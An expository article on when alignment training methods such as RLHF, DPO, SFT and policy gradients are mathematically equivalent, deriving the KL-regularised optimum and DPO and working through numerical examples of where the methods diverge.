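# When alignment methods with different justifications are mathematically equivalent

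## What does it mean for two training methods to be equivalent?

Alignment methods are training procedures for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, for example by answering questions helpfully and declining to assist with crimes. Developers of language models use several, each with its own argument for why it should work or be safe. One method is to first learn what people want and then train the model to pursue it. Another avoids reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A third has the model imitate good examples. A fourth treats the model as a predictor of text and conditions its predictions on the text being good.

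Under stated assumptions, several of these four methods share a best solution, a loss or even an update rule, although they sound quite different. Researchers call all of these cases "equivalent", along with some looser relations that hardly deserve the word. What an equivalence proves about two trained models depends on which relation holds.

### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In the reinforcement learning terms that *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the mapping from states to probabilities over actions is the policy. Multiplying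 the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response, so a policy is also a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y to a prompt x. This second view is usually simpler because it treats the whole response as a single choice.

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, often from human writers, and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of those responses. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, with no reward and no term for bad responses. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in the data. If the writers gave response B to some prompt 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, the model would do the same.

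Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. Nobody can write down such a number for "a good answer to a medical question", but people can read two answers and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model connects these picks to rewards. It is the assumption that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

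If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Because only differences matter, if r fits the comparisons, so does r plus any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that all such rewards also lead to the same optimal policy. Assuming that reward gaps determine preferences in this way is a strong assumption. Swamy and colleagues call it unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, though they adopt it for most of their analysis, as nearly everyone does. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a reward in this sense is a modelling device, distinct from human values.

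Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as three stages, starting with SFT. In the second stage, developers sample pairs of responses, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model (usually a copy of the network that outputs a single number) so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities match the answers. In the third, they train the policy to score highly on the reward model, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and penalize it for moving away from where it started.

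The starting point, normally the SFT model, is the reference policy π_ref. The charge is the KL penalty, which is a strength β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses to which π_ref gives little. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The whole objective, averaged over prompts, is

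J(π) = expected reward under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective appears when an automatic checker, such as one for mathematical answers, supplies the reward instead of people. The paper also notes that PPO and related methods optimise surrogates that only approximate J. A theorem about J therefore applies to RLHF as formally written, but may not hold exactly for RLHF in practice.

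### The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty

The objective J has an exact solution, and most equivalences between alignment methods go through it. Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the numbers π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

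π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now write the denominator as Z π_opt(y) and take log Z out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt, the KL-regularised optimum, is the only policy that maximises J, and the maximum is β log Z.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) derive the formula this way in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives the condition that Z must be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. He traces the formula back through control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity as a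 lemma, stated for each state of a sequential problem.

A small example makes the formula concrete. A prompt has three possible responses, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.7. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, so its objective is 1.027, which equals log Z. A policy that always answers C has the maximum reward of 2, but its penalty is log 5 ≈ 1.609, so its objective is 0.391, lower than the reference policy's.

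The best policy under J is therefore a compromise that still gives the worst response about 18% of the time. The balance depends on β. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives C more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 4, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.412, 0.317 and 0.271, so A remains the most likely response even though people would prefer either of the others. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this possibility to argue about when two methods differ, though their argument is disputable.

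### How much has to match

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single relation captures the everyday idea of two programs expressing the same algorithm. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, but textbooks now use division and still call it Euclid's algorithm. Somebody running it cares that subtraction is slower, while a mathematician citing it in a proof cares about the underlying idea. Whether two algorithms count as the same therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. For alignment methods, the purpose is to learn what two trained models must have in common, and the answer depends on how strong the equivalence is.

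The weakest relation that counts as equivalence is a shared optimum, meaning that perfect training by either method would end at the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF shares an optimum with fitting a policy directly to the preference comparisons, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. They assume exact optimisation and a reward model and policy that can express the same set of rewards. When there is a reference policy, they also assume realizability, meaning that the chosen class of models can represent the target exactly.

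Realizability matters because methods with the same target can produce different policies when the model cannot represent that target. Suppose the model in the three-response example could only represent policies that give A and B equal probability. Maximising J would then lead to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_opt), which answers C with probability 0.536. SFT on a large sample drawn from π_opt has the same optimum when the model is unrestricted, but it minimises KL(π_opt ‖ π), so here it would give C probability 0.529. The gap is tiny in this case, but a shared optimum does not guarantee a tiny gap in general.

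Two models trained by such methods may have nothing in common until both are close to the optimum. Even then, only their outputs are guaranteed to be similar, and only on prompts like those in training. Their weights can differ, and so can their behaviour on prompts that the objective didn't cover. A policy can also be close to the optimum and still give a rare response far too often. By the identity above, a policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_opt). If the optimum gives a harmful response one time in a million, then with β = 1, a policy that gives it one time in a thousand, and keeps the other responses in the same proportions as the optimum, falls short by about 0.006. That would be easy to miss, since training improved the objective by 0.327 in the three-response example.

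A stronger relation is having the same loss after a change of variables. A formula translates each candidate solution for one method into a candidate for the other, and the two losses agree on every matched pair, good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss this way, by rewriting the loss for fitting a reward model as a function of the policy. Because the losses agree on any dataset, even a small or lopsided one, the best-fitting solutions also match, including their flaws. If two methods share an optimum only with unlimited data, their best-fitting solutions can differ on a finite dataset.

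A change of variables does not preserve the path that gradient descent takes. Suppose we minimise (x − 1)² by gradient descent from x = 4 with step size 0.1. The first step leads to x = 3.4. If we instead write x as e^u and run gradient descent on u, with the same step size and starting point, the first step leads to x ≈ 0.36, on the other side of the solution. Both runs eventually reach x = 1, but stopping them early can give different answers, and developers routinely stop training language models before they converge.

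The next relation, having the same expected gradient, concerns the path training takes. It holds between two methods if, from the same weights, their updates are equal on average over the random samples. A standard example comes from policy gradient methods, which sample a response and adjust the weights to make it more likely, in proportion to its reward. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, so that a below-average response becomes less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action.

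Suppose the model in the three-response example has one adjustable score (a logit) per response and starts at the reference policy, where the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. Without a baseline, sampling A changes nothing because its reward is 0. With a baseline of 0.7, sampling A changes the scores for A, B and C in the proportions −0.35, +0.21 and +0.14. But averaged over all three responses, both versions change the scores in the proportions −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26.

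Schulman and colleagues prove an equivalence of this strength for soft Q-learning and a policy gradient method, provided the data are on-policy (sampled from the model at its current stage of training). Swamy and colleagues give another example involving SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which raises the probability of example responses and lowers that of the model's own samples. In a linear version of SPIN, the self-play part averages to exactly zero, leaving only the SFT gradient.

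Two methods with the same expected gradient can produce models that differ by more than noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Beyond variance reduction*. Their test problem was a choice among three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy picked the best action less than 1% of the time. They trained with natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that rescales each update, and ran it 15 times with each of several baselines. Two of the baselines were equally far above and below the one that minimises variance, so they gave the same expected gradient and the same variance. Every run with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the second-best.

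Under a low baseline, nearly every sampled action looks better than expected, so training reinforces whatever the policy happened to do. Chung and colleagues also prove a theorem for a problem of this kind: the minimum-variance baseline leads to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a noisier baseline reaches the best policy with certainty. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), attributes the benefit of a good baseline to less aggressive updates. The example is a toy problem with an unlucky start, and Chung and colleagues have a more favourable convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient in the two-action case. But it shows that two methods with the same expected gradient can end at different policies. The same expected gradient guarantees only the same average first step. After that step the two models have different weights,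 so their next average steps can differ. Their paths stay together only if the steps are very small or the samples very large.

Two training methods are equivalent in the strongest sense when they make the same update on each sample. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (Lessard and Udell, 2025) defines a precise version of this for optimisation algorithms, in which two algorithms are equivalent if, after suitable initialisation, both make the same sequence of queries (for a gradient, say) and so receive the same answers. Any quantity that depends only on those queries and answers then evolves identically in both.

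One of their examples resembles the situation in alignment. NIDS and Exact Diffusion are two algorithms that let a network of computers jointly minimise a sum of functions. The designers of NIDS reasoned about differences between successive gradients, while those of Exact Diffusion reasoned about a cycle of adapting, correcting and combining. Lessard and Udell's test shows that the two algorithms make the same queries at every step. Equivalent algorithms can still differ in memory use, speed and numerical stability, as *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms* (2021) notes. But if two alignment methods make identical updates to the same weights, using the same data in the same order and the same random draws, they produce the same model apart from rounding error. Their behaviour then matches on every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in training, which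 weaker forms of equivalence don't guarantee.

### Relations that fall short

Papers also report "connections" and "equivalences" that give no such guarantees. In one common pattern, one objective is a bound on another. If f never exceeds g, then raising f raises the guaranteed minimum for g, but the policy that maximises f can be a poor choice for g. The usual derivation of reward-weighted regression, which trains on sampled responses in proportion to their reward, uses a bound of this type. The smaller the gap between the two objectives, the more useful the bound. For example, J is a lower bound on β log Z, and the gap, β KL(π ‖ π_opt), is zero at the optimum. If a gap remains at the optimum, we can infer little from the bound about where the other method would end.

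Some methods agree only in a limit. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives a form of reinforcement learning from probability theory and recovers the ordinary kind as the rewards become infinitely large. In the three-response example, ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty would always answer C. With the rewards multiplied by ten, the KL-regularised optimum almost always answers C too. At the original rewards it answers C only about half the time, so a user would notice the difference.

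Some methods share a formula but teach the model different things because they use different weights. Many training rules have the form "weight times the gradient of log π(y|x)", summed over responses. If a rule gives a weight of 1 to every response sampled from the reference policy, the average update in the example is zero. If it weights each response by its reward instead, the average update is −0.35, +0.09, +0.26.

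### One computation, two rationales

Rationales do not correspond neatly to any of these relations. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) reject reinforcement learning as a framework for fine-tuning language models and argue that fine-tuning approximates a target distribution fixed in advance. Their objective is J, the same one that RLHF maximises, and their target is π_opt. Their reinterpretation changes none of the numbers in the three-response example, though it may well affect what a developer expects from the trained model.

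Arguments about safety rely heavily on expectations of that sort. According to charlottes's summary in *charlottes s shortform*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks anyone who proposes an alignment method to specify the goal the model should end up with and a "training rationale", which explains how training will get it there. The rationale concerns what happens inside the model, whereas J and every loss in this field score only the probabilities of its outputs. If two methods perform the same computation, can the rationale behind one make it any safer than the other?

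## How is DPO derived from the RLHF objective?

RLHF and DPO have different justifications, but DPO can be derived from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

### Two rationales

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. This method was meant for tasks that people can judge but cannot specify, such as scrambling an egg. A robot trained on a crude approximation of the reward for such a task may score well without doing what people wanted. In their experiments, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

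Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a safety argument on this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Reward modelling separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for and can check it against the user's intentions. Developers can also distinguish a wrong reward model from a policy that optimises a correct one badly. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues present the approach as a research direction that may not succeed.

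The case for DPO is more practical. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable, because developers have to train several language models and keep sampling from one of them during training. DPO replaces the last two stages, training a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, with a single classification problem on the comparisons. This makes it simpler, more stable and less computationally demanding. Dropping the reward model looks like a loss to anyone persuaded by Leike and colleagues, who wanted to inspect it, but the derivation shows how to calculate a reward from the policy.

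### From a reward to a policy and back

The KL-regularised optimum gives the best policy for a known reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any response. The second can't be computed in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses that are 100 tokens long.

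Fortunately only reward differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

Putting this difference inside σ gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, written entirely in terms of two policies. So far this is only a fact about the optimal policy, which we don't have. DPO puts a trainable policy π in its place and looks for the π that makes people's recorded choices most likely. If y_w is the response a person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

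L_DPO(π) = −average of log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] in place of the reward model's output. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the optimal policy and the reward model as two views of the same object.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each reward function differs from exactly one implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Such shifts are harmless, as the previous section explained, so requiring a reward of this form loses no generality. In the three-response example, where A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the shift is log Z ≈ 1.027, so the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.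 The prompt-dependent term also cancels when people rank several responses instead of comparing two.

### What the gradient does

Differentiating the loss gives

∇L_DPO = −β × average of σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves against this, so each comparison pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket sets how hard. If the implicit reward already favours the right response by 2, the factor is 0.12, and if it favours the wrong one by 2, the factor is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. (An appendix of their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The version in the main text is correct.)

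It helps to look at many comparisons of the same two responses. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. Some comparisons then push y₁ up and others push it down, and the average push has strength

β [p − σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))].

The bracket is the actual preference rate minus the rate that the policy implies, so training on this pair stops when the two rates match. The less popular response therefore keeps some probability, unless people chose the other response every time.

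### Checking the three-response example

The reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β was 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, C to B 73.1%, and C to A 88.1%. DPO then trains on a large set of comparisons with these rates, without access to the rewards.

The loss is lowest when the implied rates equal the observed ones. For B and A, this means

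log [π(B)/0.3] − log [π(A)/0.5] = log (0.731/0.269) = 1,

so π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) × e ≈ 1.631. The same calculation for C and A gives π(C)/π(A) = (0.2/0.5) × e² ≈ 2.956. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, π(A) = 1/(1 + 1.631 + 2.956) ≈ 0.179, and B and C get 0.292 and 0.529. These are the probabilities that we found by maximising reward minus the KL penalty. The comparison of C with B adds nothing new, but it is consistent with the others.

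For any β, the ratio is

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a perfectly trained policy satisfies this relation under either method, if the data contain the true preference rates and those rates follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### One projection or two

The check assumed unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the model predicts. Swamy and colleagues prove their theorems without either assumption, for any finite set of comparisons, with β set to 1.

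Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and rewards the policy for entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. The main assumption is that the reward models and the policies cover the same set of reward functions, with each policy's log-probabilities treated as a reward function. Because the two sets match, the reward model r̂ that best fits the comparisons is also the log-probability of the policy that best fits them. The optimum of the reinforcement learning stage is the policy proportional to exp(r̂), which is that same policy. So RLHF's second and third stages together return the same policy as direct maximum likelihood, which takes one stage.

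The second theorem restores the reference policy, so the target of the third stage is now the policy proportional to π_ref × exp(r̂). This is the policy that minimises the DPO loss. This proof needs realizability as well.

Swamy and colleagues describe both methods as projections. Projecting onto a set means finding its closest member, with distance measured here by the KL divergence, which generally changes when its two arguments are swapped. Minimising the divergence from the data to a model is the same as maximum likelihood, and it penalises the model for assigning low probability to choices that people made. Minimising the divergence from a policy to a target penalises the policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the target.

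DPO projects the data directly onto the policies in a single projection of the first kind. RLHF first projects the data onto the reward models. The resulting reward model has an optimal policy, π_opt, which RLHF then projects onto the policies that the network can represent. This is a projection of the second kind, because maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt). If the network can represent π_opt exactly, the second projection changes nothing, and RLHF and DPO reach the same policy. Swamy and colleagues treat this result as a puzzle because RLHF still produced better models in their experiments.

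### What the equivalence assumes

For RLHF and DPO to return the same policy from a given dataset, the proofs require that:

- both methods use the same comparisons, reference policy and β, with β positive and no response given zero reference probability;
- every stage of training finds the exact optimum;
- the reward models and the policies cover the same set of reward functions;
- the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all possible policies is one that the network can represent;
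- the comparisons cover enough responses to single out one best policy;
- both methods use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn rewards into preference probabilities.

The original DPO derivation meets the third and fourth conditions automatically because it treats both the reward model and the policy as tables with a free entry for every response, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Real networks may not meet these conditions. For example, developers have paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. However, the sets of possible reward models and policies don't always have to match. Shi and colleagues show that with unlimited Bradley-Terry data, it is enough that the reward models include the true reward and the policies include its optimal policy.

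Swamy and colleagues say their result holds regardless of coverage, meaning that the two methods have the same *set* of optima. But a particular DPO run and a particular RLHF run can easily end at different optima when the data doesn't cover every response. Suppose the dataset in our example compares A with B but never includes C. The comparisons fix π(B)/π(A) at 1.631 but don't constrain π(C), so a policy that answers C 90% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that does so 5% of the time. RLHF has the same freedom one stage earlier, when it fits the reward model, because the data doesn't determine C's reward. Each of these policies is optimal for some reward model that fits the data perfectly.

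The equivalence requires both methods to use the Bradley-Terry formula, but it doesn't require people's preferences to follow it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a population whose members want different things, so that no single reward explains their choices. DPO and RLHF still agree with each other, but neither finds the policy that would be best for average utility. As an extreme example, suppose 70% of people prefer B to A, 70% prefer C to B, and 70% prefer A to C, with equal numbers of each comparison. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged, even though there was a clear majority preference in every comparison.

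Yang and colleagues argue for one more condition, that the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The example with β = 4 violates this condition, because the optimum gives A a probability of 41% and B only 32%, although 73.1% of people prefer B. But the ratio formula above, with β = 4, leads DPO to the same policy, so the methods still agree.

Yang and colleagues' proof that the condition is necessary is flawed. They shift some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one and show that the DPO loss falls, but they count only comparisons that the preferred response won. Once we include the 26.9% that B lost to A, moving away from the shared optimum raises the loss. The same step in their proof would also work when their condition holds, which would contradict the other half of their theorem. A developer can still use the condition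 to check whether the optimal policy shared by both methods ranks responses the way people do, which it may not with a strong KL penalty and a poor reference policy.

### Same optimum, different training

In the previous section's terms, DPO has the same loss as RLHF's reward-modelling stage after a change of variables, but it shares only an optimum with RLHF as a whole. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that the two methods take different paths and converge at different speeds, even when they reach the same solution.

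The difference appears at the first step. Suppose the model in our example has one adjustable score per response, starts at the reference policy, and is trained on each of the three pairs equally often. DPO's average update changes the scores for A, B and C in the proportions −0.61, 0 and +0.61. B's score doesn't change because its win over A raises it as much as its loss to C lowers it. The policy gradient update from the previous section changes the scores in the proportions −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26.

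The two methods also train on different text. In the standard DPO recipe, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, collect labels, and train on that fixed dataset. Lambert stresses that RLHF's last stage draws fresh responses from the policy as it changes. The reward model scores these responses, which no person has compared. Christiano and colleagues also collected new human comparisons during training, because this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The theorems don't cover that version, since its dataset depends on what the policy does during training.

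Halfway through training, a model may start to give fluent, confident but false answers of a kind absent from the original comparisons. In RLHF, the reward model scores those answers, accurately or not, and the next update uses the score. The DPO loss has no term for them, so their probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other responses.

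## Under what conditions do DPO and RLHF give different policies?

DPO and RLHF return the same policy under the assumptions listed above, but real training violates most of them. The two methods can then give different policies, and which method works better depends on which assumption fails.

### When a network cannot represent its target

Shi and colleagues keep the assumptions of unlimited Bradley-Terry data and exact optimisation, but allow for a reward model that cannot represent the true reward and a policy network that cannot represent the KL-regularised optimum. They score the final policies by J, computed with the true reward.

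One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, illustrates all four combinations. A prompt has two good answers, each with a reward of 1, and a bad answer with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. A restricted policy network always gives the bad answer a log-probability halfway between those of the two good answers, so it can make the bad answer unlikely only by making one of the good answers even less likely. A restricted reward model gives the bad answer a reward halfway between those of the two good answers.

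| Reward model | Policy network | J after RLHF | J after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If only the policy is restricted, RLHF gives the better policy. Its reward model is correct, so the reinforcement learning stage finds the best policy available, which gives one of the good answers almost every time. DPO stays at the reference policy, which has the lowest J of any policy this network can represent. Each good answer beats the bad one in 73.1% of comparisons, but raising the probability of one good answer lowers that of the other, so the two effects cancel. The expected policy gradient is also zero at the reference policy, but reinforcement learning amplifies a small random change, while DPO reverses it. Shi and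 colleagues prove that RLHF never does worse than DPO in this situation, because it maximises J directly.

If only the reward model is restricted, DPO does better than RLHF in this example. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF's last stage keeps the reference policy. DPO doesn't use that reward model and reaches the true optimum. In general, DPO never does worse than RLHF under this restriction.

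When both networks are restricted in the same way, DPO and RLHF give the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues' theorem implies. With different restrictions, either method can give the better policy, sometimes by luck. In one construction, the reward model can express only one reward function, which wrongly ranks a good answer below the bad one. RLHF still gets a J of 0.729, better than DPO's 0.667, because the false ranking moves the policy towards the other good answer. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but the difference in J is only about 0.000005. These constructions prove that neither method is always better, but they don't show how large the gap is for a real model.

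Collecting new comparisons during training sometimes helps. Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy and trains on fresh labels for them. Shi and colleagues find numerically that this doesn't solve DPO's problem in an example like the one above, where only the policy is restricted. But online DPO can do better than both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward model and the policy share a restriction. In their example, the answers have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, the last answer is tied to the other two, and the policy can only move a limited distance. With β = 1, DPO and RLHF give the best answer about 59% of the time, and online DPO gives it about 87% of the time. The fixed dataset keeps comparing the second-best answer with the worst one, which pulls the policy back towards the second-best answer. Online DPO makes fewer of these comparisons as the policy improves.

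Which restriction is more common in practice? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for the first token must already reflect how good the likely continuations are. For each token, the optimal policy has to encode

β log (average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations).

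The optimal policy depends on both the reward and the reference policy, so it can be complicated even if the reward is simple. A policy model is therefore more likely to fail to represent the optimal policy than a reward model of the same size is to fail to represent the reward, which favours RLHF. But reward models are commonly much smaller than the policy, which works in DPO's favour. Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million weights, fit this account.

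### When the mix of comparisons matters

A restricted policy can also make DPO's result depend on which response pairs are in the dataset. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) treat each reward function as a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards that a policy network can express form a surface in this space, usually with far fewer dimensions. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface, choosing the point whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. The distance is the sum of the KL divergences for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data.

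If the true reward lies on the surface, the weights don't matter, because one point on it matches every pair exactly. Otherwise DPO has to misfit some pairs, and the weights determine which ones.

Their example has three responses, Best, Middle and Worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives Best, Middle and Worst probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so raising Middle lowers Best. Gopalan and colleagues analyse this for large β, but the effect doesn't depend on that. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the results are:

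| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between Middle and Worst | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.167 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.419 |

In the second row, people prefer Middle to Worst 73.1% of the time, and DPO raises θ until the policy implies the same rate. Because θ also controls Best, the probability of Best drops from 33% to 9%, although nobody expressed a preference against it. This happens even with accurate, unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. DPO makes the policy worse here, whereas it left the policy unchanged in Shi and colleagues' symmetric example.

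RLHF can't lower the expected reward like this if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, so any policy with a lower expected reward than the reference policy would also have a lower J.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It uses the fact that when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference, many different rewards lead to the same RLHF policy. Adding δ(y) to each reward doesn't change this policy if δ(y) ∇log π(y) averages to zero under the reference policy. In the example, this is true whenever δ is the same for Best and Middle. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 therefore split into a part that the policy can express (0.5, −0.5 and 0) and a part that doesn't affect the RLHF policy (1.5, 1.5 and 0).

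AuxDPO adds the δ values to DPO's implicit rewards and trains them along with the policy. The δ values account for whatever the policy can't express, so the mix of comparisons no longer affects the result. The match with RLHF is only approximate for smaller β. In this example, at β = 1, AuxDPO would give Best 51% of the time and RLHF would give it 66% of the time.

The repair is harder to justify for large models. If a network has many more weights than the dataset has responses, usually only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, which reduces the method to ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty and deliberately keeps δ away from zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It still did better than DPO in tests. After training on a general preference dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult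 exam questions, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. Gopalan and colleagues didn't train an RLHF model for comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF's policy.

### When comparisons are scarce

Two networks that can both represent their targets may still need different amounts of data to learn them. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens and each token has d numerical features. The reward for the first token depends on only k of those features, so a reward model can be fit by searching for a solution that uses few features. In DPO, the policy's choice of first token also depends on the likely second token, which in this task adds a term involving all d features.

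They measure the error as the average squared mistake in the reward differences between the compared responses. With n comparisons, they show that

- DPO's error is at least of order d/n;
- the reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d / n).

Ignoring constant factors, the bound for DPO is larger when n < d²/(k log d). The theorem also needs n to be at least of order d. Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 10 matter:

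| Comparisons (n) | Lower bound for DPO | Upper bound for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.096 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| 1,086,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The bounds therefore separate the two methods between roughly ten thousand and one million comparisons. Above that range, they don't show which is better, because DPO's true error may be well above its lower bound and the reward model's well below its upper bound. The corresponding bounds on the quality of the final policy are weaker and separate the methods only up to about 48,000 comparisons, again ignoring constants and some data-dependent factors.

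This advantage comes from fitting the reward model with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which favours reward models that use few features. For an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, the known upper bound on the error is also of order d/n, so RLHF as developers usually run it has no guaranteed advantage.

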